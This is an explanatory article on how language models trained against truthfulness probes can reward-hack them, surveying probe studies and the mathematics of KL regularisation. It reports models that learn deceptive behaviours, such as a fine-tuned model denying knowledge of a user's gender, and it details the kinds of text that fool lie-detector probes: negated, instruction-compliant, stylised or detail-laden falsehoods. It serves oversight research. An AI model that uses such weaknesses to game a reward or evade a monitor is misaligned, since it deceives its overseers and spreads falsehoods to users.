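# Reward hacking of truthfulness probes, and how well KL regularisation limits it

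## What a truthfulness probe is and how a model is trained on its score

A truthfulness probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and returns a score for how likely a text is to be true, or honest. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes to produce those probabilities. Researchers have mostly used probes to study or monitor models, but some now use the probe's score to train a model to give higher-scoring responses. The model being trained is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

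Such training can make the policy more truthful, but it can also teach the policy to write false or meaningless text that the probe scores highly, which is a form of reward hacking. The usual safeguard is to penalise the policy for moving away from a fixed reference model, as measured by KL divergence.

People want a reward of this kind because the alternatives are weak or expensive. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method, trains a policy on a score learned from people's judgements, and people approve of errors they don't notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave evaluators three to ten minutes to judge each output. After RLHF, the evaluators' false positive rate (the share of wrong outputs they accepted) rose by 24.1% on a question-answering task and 18.3% on a programming task, while the models got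 no better at the tasks. Proper fact-checking avoids this problem but is expensive, because one long answer may contain several claims, and checking each may require a large model with web search. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, estimate that running their probes costs about a ninetieth as much per rewarded correction as running their fact-checker.

### Truth, belief and deception

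"Truthful" can mean that a statement is true, that the model represents it as true, or that the speaker is not deceiving anyone. A question about the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, shows how these meanings differ.

| What happens | Statement true? | Represented as true? | Deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model represents Canberra as the capital and answers "Sydney" to mislead | No | No | Yes |
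| The model represents Sydney as the capital and answers "Sydney" | No | Yes | No |
| The model represents Sydney as the capital and answers "Canberra" to mislead | Yes | No | Yes |
| The model represents Canberra as the capital and writes "Sydney" because the user asked for a false sentence | No | No | No |

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) bases its definitions on this separation. A model is accurate when its belief matches the facts, and it lies when it makes a statement that differs from its belief, intending the listener to accept the statement. Whether language models have beliefs in the human sense is disputed, so the paper uses a testable definition of belief as the answer a model gives consistently when it is not under pressure to say otherwise. *Truthful AI* (2021) draws a similar line between a truthful system, which mostly avoids stating falsehoods, and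 an honest one, which asserts nothing that it does not believe. But it defines a lie without reference to belief, as a false statement selected strategically for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. By that definition, a policy that training has pushed towards high-scoring falsehoods is lying, whatever its activations represent.

Work on probes usually uses even narrower definitions. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) considers only whether simple factual statements are true or false. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) calls a response deceptive when earlier context in the conversation directly contradicts it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Language Reward Models* (Macijauskas, 2023) uses "honesty" and "truthfulness" interchangeably to mean accuracy on selected yes/no question sets. A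 result about one of these three properties may not hold for the others.

### Fitting a probe to labelled texts

The builder of a supervised probe first collects texts with known labels. Marks and Tegmark, for example, filled templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" with correct and incorrect pairs. A model computes in a stack of layers, each of which updates a vector of numbers, often thousands long, for every token. The builder runs each text through the model and records this vector, called the activations, at one layer and one token position.

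It matters which layer and token a probe reads. To choose them, Marks and Tegmark took two prompts that differed only in whether the last statement was true, copied activations from one run into the other, and measured how much the model's true-or-false verdict shifted. One group of influential activations was at the end of the statement and its closing punctuation, where information about the whole sentence seems to collect. For a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, they therefore read activations from layer 15 at the punctuation mark.

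The last step fits a logistic regression to the recorded vectors:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of 2 gives about 0.88. Fitting means choosing the w and b that make the known labels most probable. If the positive label is "deceptive", the same formula gives a lie detector, and *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses it as the baseline for comparison with more complex probes. Cundy and Gleave built their lie detector this way from the middle layer of a Llama model, at the last token of the response, and trained it on 5% of a 65,000-example dataset.

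A simpler method, the mass-mean probe, sets w to the average activation on true texts minus the average on false texts. Marks and Tegmark found that it was about as accurate as logistic regression and that its directions had more causal effect on the model's output. If a second feature overlaps with truth in the activations, logistic regression tilts w to reduce the interference, so w no longer points along the truth feature.

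Neither method guarantees that the fitted direction represents truth. In Marks and Tegmark's city statements, truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the probability a language model assigns to the statement, so a probe fitted to these statements alone might detect plausibility instead. The correlation is −0.63 when the statements are negated with "not", so plausibility is a poor guide to the label in a training set that mixes both versions.

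### Finding a truth direction without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no labels. It relies on the logical fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be correct answers to a clear yes/no question.

For each question, the method forms a contrast pair by adding "Yes" to one copy and "No" to the other, and records the activations for both texts. The activations differ because the texts end in different words and because one text is true and the other false. To remove the effect of the final word, the method subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. A probe of the same form as before then turns each resulting vector into a probability that the text is true, p⁺ for the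 "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text.

With no labels to fit, the method adjusts the probe to make two penalties small:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

If the probe gives p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. A probe that always answers 0.5 has a consistency loss of 0 but a confidence loss of 0.25, while one that gives both texts a probability of 0 has a consistency loss of 1 and a confidence loss of 0. After fitting, the probability that the answer is "Yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 in the first example.

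The losses do not determine which end of the direction means true. A probe that gives every true text 1 and every false text 0 has a total loss of zero, and so does a probe that does the reverse. Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy on the test set. With that choice, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. Macijauskas, reviewing the method, notes a more fundamental objection from later critics, that features other than the model's beliefs can satisfy the same consistency property and the search may find one of those instead.

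### Measuring a probe's errors

A probe returns a number, so to use it as a monitor, the user sets a threshold and flags every response that scores above it. For a lie detector, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of deceptive responses that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truthful responses that it flags.

If a detector gives four deceptive responses scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five truthful ones scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, a threshold of 0.5 flags three of the deceptive responses and one of the truthful ones, for a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches every deceptive response but doubles the FPR to 40%. Raising it to 0.75 flags no truthful responses but misses half of the deceptive ones. Cundy and Gleave's detector had the same trade-off on real data, with its TPR rising from 35% to 99.8% as they allowed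 the FPR to rise from 0 to 25%.

AUROC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR, measures the ranking without a threshold. It equals the chance that a random deceptive response scores above a random truthful one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of a lie and a truth. The lies at 0.9 and 0.8 each score above all five truths, the lie at 0.6 scores above four and the lie at 0.3 scores above three, so the AUROC is 17/20, or 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still have a poor TPR at the low false positive rates that a developer would tolerate. AUROC also describes performance only on the texts in the test set, and training changes which texts the detector scores.

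An AUROC below 0.5 means that the probe's ranking is reversed, but the truth may still be decodable from the model's activations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a model that learns to report a secret bit (0 or 1) to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. On ally trials, the true answer is always the answer the task prescribes, so a probe fitted only to those trials could be tracking either one. Tested on rival trials of a policy that lied every time, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006. Probes fitted to ally and rival trials together reached 1.000 on the same activations, though Jayabahu acknowledges that they also had about twice as many training examples and that the prompt itself stated the bit.

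### Where the probe enters training

In reinforcement learning, the developer draws a prompt, the policy generates a response, a scoring function rates it, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-rated responses more likely. A learned scoring function is called a reward model, and a probe can serve directly as one. Macijauskas built reward models for "honesty" by attaching probes to pre-trained language models. Prasad and colleagues use probe scores to reward a policy for retracting or correcting claims that another probe has flagged as probably made up.

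The probe can also be used one step earlier, when the preference data is labelled. Cundy and Gleave simulate a cheap labeller who prefers deceptive responses unless the lie detector flags them. A reward model learns from the resulting preference dataset, and the policy trains against that reward model, never directly against the detector. The detector's misses still affect the policy, because in these simulated comparisons the labeller prefers an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time.

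A third use of the probe, best-of-n sampling, does not change the policy's weights. The policy produces n candidate responses, and the developer keeps the one that the probe scores highest. Prasad and colleagues apply this method to their trained policy's corrections. Choosing the highest score still favours responses that the probe overrates, and a larger n gives such responses more chances to appear.

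The developer also chooses which model's activations the probe reads. A frozen probe reads a fixed model. The policy writes a response, the developer runs the text through the fixed model, and the probe scores the resulting activations, so training can raise the score only by changing the text. A live probe reads the policy's own activations while it writes. These shift as the weights change, so the score could also rise because the policy has come to represent the same false sentence differently. Prasad and colleagues use the base model's activations to compute the reward during training. They use the policy's own activations only afterwards, to rank samples, on the grounds that the two models share a starting point and so keep similar features.

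Refitting a live probe as the policy changes can introduce errors, even though the aim is to keep the probe accurate. Jayabahu gave one Llama model 14 different system prompts without changing its weights. On the rival trials, a single probe fitted once on another prompt had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000, whereas probes refitted for each prompt ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. For one prompt, the single probe scored 0.986 and the refitted probe scored 0.080, although both had classified the honest ally trials perfectly.

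### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

The training score is a proxy for something the developer cannot measure on every response. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between the true objective and the proxy, for a given prompt and response, the proxy gap. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts probability towards responses that score well on the proxy while the true objective gets worse. The gaps may be small on ordinary text and cancel out, but training does not sample ordinary text evenly. It moves the policy towards high scores, including mistakenly high ones, and mistakes are most likely on text unlike anything in the scorer's training data.

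A model trained on a truthfulness probe's score may learn to produce fluent falsehoods, or text that makes no statement at all. Developers guard against the second outcome. Cundy and Gleave added a few hundred examples of random tokens and cut-off responses to their reward model's training data, each with a reward of −5. Prasad and colleagues multiply the probe's score by ratings for legibility and for staying on topic, because fitting a probe to judge corrections doesn't train it to measure either.

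Overoptimisation describes the same failure over time: training continues after increases in the score have stopped improving true quality. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use a stricter definition, in which a further gain in the score must lower the true reward. They trace the standard picture to earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues, where true reward first rises as the policy moves away from its starting point, then levels off or falls. If that picture is right, it makes sense to limit how far the policy can move.

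### The KL penalty

The usual training objective subtracts a charge for distance from the score:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

In this expression x is a prompt from the training set and y is a response that the policy π generates for it. The number r(x, y) is the reward, here the probe's score or the output of a reward model trained on the probe's labels, and E stands for the average over prompts and responses. The reference model π₀ is often the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The KL coefficient β sets the price of each unit of distance, and the distance itself, for one prompt, is

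KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where the sum runs over all possible responses y, and π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives y in reply to x. The objective averages this quantity over prompts. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Take a prompt with only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. Then

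KL = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

Suppose the probe scores A at 1 and B at 0. Raising the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.9 then raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.9. At β = 0.5 the penalty is 0.184, so the objective rises from 0.5 to 0.716. At β = 2 the penalty is 0.736, so the objective falls to 0.164 and the policy does better by not changing. These figures are the same whether A is true or false, because the objective depends only on the probe's scores and the KL penalty.

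In practice, there are too many possible responses to sum over, so implementations estimate the penalty from the tokens the policy generates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the penalty at each token as β times the token's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model, with β multiplying the whole difference. The reward usually arrives once, at the end of the response. The penalty for a single sample can be negative (B in the example has a log-ratio of −1.609), but the average over the policy's responses is never below zero.

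The penalty has been part of the method since early work on language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) uses it to encourage varied output, to help keep text coherent and on topic, and to stop the policy from drifting too far from the range where the reward model is valid. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) also uses it to keep the policy's output close to what the reward model saw in training. Applying this reasoning to a probe assumes that the probe works well on the kind of text the reference model tends to write. Some researchers cap the divergence instead of penalising it. Aouad and colleagues maximise the score subject to such a cap, or KL budget, and a larger β in the penalised form corresponds to a smaller budget.

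KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from π₀, so penalising it does little to prevent false answers that π₀ already tends to give. If π₀ gives a certain false answer half the time, a policy that always gives it has a KL divergence from π₀ of only ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, on that prompt. Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend a strong KL penalty with an honest reference model.

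## What tests of probes show about false statements that score well

If a probe used as a reward function misses a false statement, training makes statements of that kind more common, whereas a monitor that makes the same mistake lets through only that one statement. Most studies of probes test only the monitoring case. Researchers fit a probe, run it on texts from a fixed model or a prepared dataset, and count its errors. The effect of those errors on a policy has to be inferred, though the inference is fairly direct.

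### Features that accompany truth in the training data

A probe learns whatever best predicts its labels, which may not be truth. To test this, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, fitted probes to the activations of LLaMA 30b on true and false statements about animals, cities, inventions and similar topics. The probes were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts, a topic left out of the training data, but only 37–41% accurate, which is worse than guessing, when those statements were negated, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the un-negated facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 53–60%.

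The property "true and contains no negation" would have fitted the original data as well as truth did. Levinstein and Herrmann list other candidates, including "true and commonly believed", "true and expressed in the style of Wikipedia" and "accepted by the scientific community". They argue that more varied data can rule out some of these but not all, because people can reliably label only clear, checkable statements. A statement like "France is hexagonal" can't be reliably labelled, so it stays out of the training set. If the probe has learned what most people believe, training a policy on its score rewards popular misconceptions. Training also rewards false negated sentences over true ones if the probe's scores are reversed for negated sentences.

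Methods that use no labels have a worse version of this problem. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that CCS cannot distinguish truth from any other yes/no feature of the questions. Let h be 1 if a question mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

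confidence loss = [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0

Farquhar and colleagues proved that a CCS probe can get the best possible score without tracking truth. The proof doesn't show that the search will find such a probe, so they also ran experiments. They took film reviews, asked whether each was positive or negative, and ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed" at random. Accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance, and many of the CCS probes predicted the random word perfectly.

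In a more realistic test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice and described her as an expert that everyone copies. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's randomly assigned opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched. In a subtler version, Alice answered the example questions wrongly only when the text was about a company, and almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer on new company texts. A policy trained to raise such a probe's score could learn to agree with whatever opinion the prompt contains.

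Logistic regression with labels did well in all of these experiments, so labels can protect against a feature that varies independently of them, but not against one that varies with them. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) looked for features of the second kind in eight linear probes from earlier work. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer factual questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once as a character who rejects basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an assistant, even if the character would believe it, because the user reads the same false statement either way.

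In the first test, each answer followed the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The second test put the true and false answers after the same character's prompt. Further tests reversed the usual associations between truth and other features of an answer. In the likelihood test, examples in the prompt made the false answer more probable. In the compliance test, only the false answer obeyed a formatting instruction. For example, if the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, "[11]" is wrong but compliant, while "(13)" is right but not compliant. The table gives the AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones.

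| Training data for the probe | Separate prompts | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.170 |
| The model's own replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.141 |
| Cundy and Gleave's truthful and deceptive replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 0.032 |
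| Statements, plus questions with an instruction to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0.032 means the wrong but compliant answer outscored the right one in about 97% of pairs. All but one of the earlier probes fell below chance on this test, and that one scored only 0.196 with separate prompts. If such a probe were the reward, a policy would score higher by doing what the prompt asks, whether or not its answers were true. Developers usually want models to follow instructions, so they might mistake this change for an improvement.

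The last row shows results for the new probe that von Klinski and colleagues built to break these associations. Its perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are unsurprising, as they acknowledge, but it also did best with the shared prompt, which suggests that the associations had caused part of the earlier failures. They don't explain all of those failures. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe that reads replies to "Did you lie?" was almost perfect on every test for a known association, yet had an AUROC of 0.171 with the shared prompt. Some other feature must have caused that result, and a policy in training can exploit a feature that no researcher has identified.

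Even a probe that tracked truth perfectly would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some open models reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false. A reward for truth alone does not discourage a policy from making such statements.

### Texts unlike the training data

Sometimes the model's activations themselves separate truth from falsehood less well. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typos, translating them, negating them or changing the word order. They refitted the probes to each altered set, so any drop in performance could not come from applying an old probe to new text. On simple statements in their original form, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC fell as the statements' perplexity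 rose, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. Ten models from four families showed a similar decline. On a multiple-choice benchmark, the decline persisted even on questions that the 8B model answered correctly.

A KL penalty is best suited to limiting this kind of error, which occurs on text that the reference model would rarely write. It protects less against the errors on negated and compliant answers, which are ordinary fluent text.

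A change in style can make a probe fail even when the activations still carry information about whether an answer is honest. In the single-author preprint *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) instructed Gemma 3 models of four sizes to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. The best probe for each model had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on plain answers. When the answers came in one of eight styles, including slang, poetry and formal academic prose, the probe for the largest model did no better than chance. Adding four of the styles to the training data brought the average AUROC on the other four back to 0.983, so most of the failure came from narrow training data.

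Probes also transfer poorly between kinds of deception. Kumar tested the same probes on examples from the MASK benchmark, in which a model's answer contradicts its own belief, and the AUROC for the largest model was 0.147. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Llama 3.3 70B. Every probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes trained on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, failed on the paper's five other types of truth, and a probe trained on another kind of lie scored about 0.28 on those types. A single probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, so the activations contain a direction that works across them. The builder needs examples of each kind to find that direction, and a policy in training may produce a kind that nobody has collected.

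If a probe ranks at chance on some type of text, training on its scores does not consistently favour true statements over false ones. A probe with an AUROC of 0.147 usually scores false statements higher than true ones, so training would push the policy towards false statements.

The studies so far used lies from prompts or prepared datasets. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) also tested lies that models learned through fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to produce 13 models with hidden behaviours. One tailors its replies to a user it takes to be female, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The models write out their reasoning before answering, and the researchers kept only lies that contradicted a belief shown in this reasoning.

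One of their detectors followed the design from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). It is trained on factual statements that follow instructions to be honest or dishonest, and it averages its scores over the tokens of a response. Its median AUROC fell from 0.91 on lies the model was prompted to tell to 0.75 on lies it was trained to tell. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5. The probe could still rank some lies below honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary text no longer separated them.

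On a base Qwen model that was only prompted to hide the user's gender, the same type of probe had an AUROC of 0.68, so fine-tuning was not the only cause of its poor performance on this type of lie. A second probe, which reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?", did well on the prompted model, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, and did worse only on the fine-tuned models. For this second probe, training that never used its score was enough to make it less accurate. Cooney and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not test detectors under direct optimisation.

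### Labels from people who were misled

A probe learns to predict its labels, including the labellers' mistakes. Random mistakes add noise to the training data, but mistakes that follow a pattern are worse because the probe can learn the pattern.

Suppose labellers judge 500 true and 500 false answers. A hundred of the false answers contain convincing detail, and the labellers accept 80 of these as true. They label everything else correctly. A probe that perfectly tracks truth agrees with 920 of the 1,000 labels. A probe that approves any answer that is true or detailed agrees with 980, because it disagrees with the labellers only on the 20 detailed falsehoods they rejected. The second probe fits the training data better, and it also looks better on a test set from the same labellers. A policy trained on its score can get the top score for any falsehood by adding convincing detail.

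Levinstein and Herrmann argue that with inaccurate labels, a probe might do better by detecting what is commonly believed than by detecting truth. They don't test this on mislabelled data, but the kind of mistake it requires does happen. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, evaluators accepted more wrong answers after RLHF, so their labels would have approved the errors that training had made persuasive. Farquhar and colleagues see a further difficulty for models that know more than people do, since a supervised probe would need accurate labels on questions that its labellers can't answer.

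Even specialist datasets can contain many wrong labels. Cooney and colleagues audited a published lie-detection dataset that labels a model's wrong answer a lie if the model answers correctly when the question looks harmless. Their checking model disagreed with 34% of the answer keys behind the "lying" labels and 13% of those behind the "honest" ones. These disagreements point to faulty answer keys rather than persuasive falsehoods, so they don't show that probes learn to reward persuasion.

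In Kumar's data, between 29% and 41% of the examples labelled "deceptive" may contain no deception, because the model gave the correct answer despite an instruction to lie. The probe separated these from honest answers just as well as it separated real lies, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.998 for the 4-billion-parameter model. It therefore seems to detect the instruction to lie, or the model's response to that instruction, rather than whether the answer is false. This probe might not penalise a policy that comes to make false statements under ordinary prompts, which contain no such instruction.

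### Why a high AUROC says little about training

AUROC weights every pair of a true and a false text in the test set equally. Training concentrates on the highest-scoring texts, where a few errors can matter more than all the correctly ranked pairs.

Suppose a probe scores 1,000 true and 1,000 false answers. Five of the false answers score above every true one, and the other 995 score below every true one, so the AUROC is 995/1,000, or 0.995. Now suppose we draw n answers at random, with repeats allowed, and keep the one with the highest score.

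| Answers drawn (n) | Chance that the kept answer is false |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 2.6% |
| 100 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 92% |

Selection helps at first, because almost any sample of ten answers includes a true one that scores higher than the ordinary falsehoods. Larger samples are increasingly likely to include one of the five overrated falsehoods, which is then selected because it scores highest. The probe and its AUROC are the same in every row. This is overoptimisation, and reinforcement learning can take it further than sampling because it raises the probability of the overrated answers.

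A test set may also miss these errors altogether. If one false answer in 10,000 fools the probe, a test set with 1,000 false answers has about a 90% chance of containing none that do, and the measured AUROC can be 1. The harm these errors do then depends on whether the policy can find them.

The TPR at a low FPR is more informative than the AUROC, because it shows how many lies score like honest answers. A detector that catches only 73.2% of lies at an FPR of 1% can still have an AUROC as high as 0.997. However, the TPR depends on how the threshold is set. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught 96% of lies in role-play scenarios at an FPR of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The probe judges each response by its average score, but the code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens pooled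 across responses. With the threshold set on response averages, the TPR was 73.2%. Both figures are for lies that nobody had selected for their ability to pass the probe.

### Whether larger models make probes safer

These errors may shrink as models improve, if larger models represent truth more cleanly, and some evidence supports this. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes to recognise deceptive arguments by Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy was at chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70–80% for those above 7 billion, and over 90% for versions trained to reason. Cooney and colleagues tested two activation probes and two other kinds of detector on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

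Both studies measured detection on the kinds of deception the researchers had set up, and Cooney and colleagues' comparison across models covers only prompted lies. Tests of generalisation are less encouraging. Kumar trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on the MASK examples. Its AUROC was 0.797 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.854 at 4 billion, 0.433 at 12 billion and 0.222 at 27 billion, although it never fell below 0.98 on role-played deception. Haller and colleagues found signs that larger Llama 3.1 models lose the separation between true and false statements faster as the wording becomes less familiar. Von Klinski and colleagues found the compliance failures in a model with 70 billion parameters.

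Model size may not be the cause of these failures. Kumar's probe for the largest model regained its accuracy under changes of style once its training data included some, so on that test the apparent harm from scale came from the data. The results are consistent with a narrower version of the reply: larger models make truth easier to read on text that resembles the probe's training data, but the probe's errors on other text still depend on what that data covered. Better data doesn't remove every error, either. On GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models that Cooney and colleagues tested, the best detector that didn't read the model's written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91, after extensive tuning of its data and design and with no policy being trained to raise its score.

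## What the mathematics says a KL penalty can and cannot guarantee

The KL penalty is meant to limit how often a trained policy gives the false answers that its probe overrates. The standard objective has an exact formula for its optimal policy, so one can calculate how often that policy gives such answers from the probe's scores and the reference model's probabilities.

### The policy that the penalty selects

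If the policy can represent any distribution over responses, exactly one distribution maximises the penalised objective for a prompt x:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes two steps. Rearranging the formula gives r = β · ln(π*/π₀) + β · ln Z, and putting this into the objective gives

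E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximises the objective. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes this proof and notes that the result was already well known.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as a rule for updating beliefs. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. β then sets how strongly a difference in score counts as evidence. If one response scores 0.08 higher than another, training multiplies the odds in its favour by exp(0.08/β), which is 2.2 at β = 0.1 and about 2,980 at β = 0.01.

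Without a KL penalty, the policy that maximises reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or shares it among several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues point out that this collapse would happen even if the reward were perfect. They also distinguish two training problems, aiming at the wrong distribution and failing to reach the target distribution. A probe that overrates falsehoods causes the first problem, and a better training algorithm then only brings the policy closer to the wrong target. They acknowledge that their account offers little help with choosing β.

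### An example with three kinds of answer

Consider a prompt to which the reference model gives a true answer 60% of the time, a plain falsehood 39% of the time, and a falsehood that fools the probe 1% of the time. The probe scores these at 0.90, 0.10 and 0.98. At β = 0.1, the three weights in the formula are

true: 0.60 · e⁹ ≈ 4,862

plain falsehood: 0.39 · e¹ ≈ 1.06

probe-fooling falsehood: 0.01 · e^9.8 ≈ 180

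They add up to about 5,043, so the best policy tells the truth 4,862/5,043 of the time, or 96%. The same calculation for other values of β gives the rest of the table.

| β | True | Plain falsehood | Probe-fooling falsehood | Mean score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.59 | 0 |
| 1 | 76% | 22% | 1.4% | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 0.02% | 3.6% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
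| 0.02 | 52% | 0% | 48% | 0.94 | 1.77 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 0% | 98% | 0.98 | 4.43 |

Relaxing the penalty improves truthfulness at first, because the probe correctly identifies plain falsehoods, which are the most common error. By β = 0.1 these have almost disappeared. The only way left to raise the score is to replace true answers with false ones that fool the probe, and at β = 0.02 the policy is less truthful than the reference model. The mean score keeps rising down the table, so a developer who watched only the score would miss the decline in truthfulness.

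As β falls, the formula raises the probability of every response that scores above the policy's current mean and lowers the probability of every response that scores below it. True answers score 0.90, so their share grows until the mean score reaches 0.90, then falls. The turning point is near β = 0.15, where their share is about 97%. Developers could treat a mean score well above what the probe gives to known true answers as a warning sign. It isn't proof of reward hacking, because real true answers vary in score and the policy may have moved towards the ones that score best.

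Making the fooling text rarer helps only modestly. In the example, probe-fooling answers become more common than true ones once β falls below 0.08/ln(0.60/0.01), or 0.0195. If the reference model gave them once in a million responses instead of once in a hundred, this threshold would fall only to about 0.006. The text would be ten thousand times rarer but the threshold only about three times lower, because the score difference is exponentiated, so rarity affects the threshold only logarithmically. In practice rarity may protect more than this, since reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy samples.

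How the probe ranks the highest-scoring answers matters more. If the falsehoods that fool the probe scored 0.89 instead of 0.98, true answers would have the highest score, and their share would approach 100% as β fell to zero. A value of β also means little by itself, because the formula depends only on score differences divided by β. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so the same β can be strict for one reward and loose for another.

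### What a limit on KL divergence guarantees

The results in the table depend on the scores. A limit on the KL divergence itself gives a weaker guarantee, but one that holds for any probe. Take any set of responses, such as all those that fool the probe, and let q be its total probability under the reference model and p its probability under the policy. Then

KL(π ‖ π₀) ≥ p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

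because grouping responses into two sets can only reduce the divergence. With q = 0.01 and p = 0.22, the right-hand side is 0.680 − 0.186 = 0.494 nats. With p = 0.23 it is 0.528. A policy within 0.5 nats of the reference model therefore can't produce the fooling text more than about 22% of the time, however highly the probe rates it.

The next table gives this maximum for other limits and other reference models.

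| KL limit (nats) | Reference produces it 1% of the time | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 17% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 38% | 66% |
| 1 | 36% | 56% | 86% |
| 2 | 58% | 82% | 100% |

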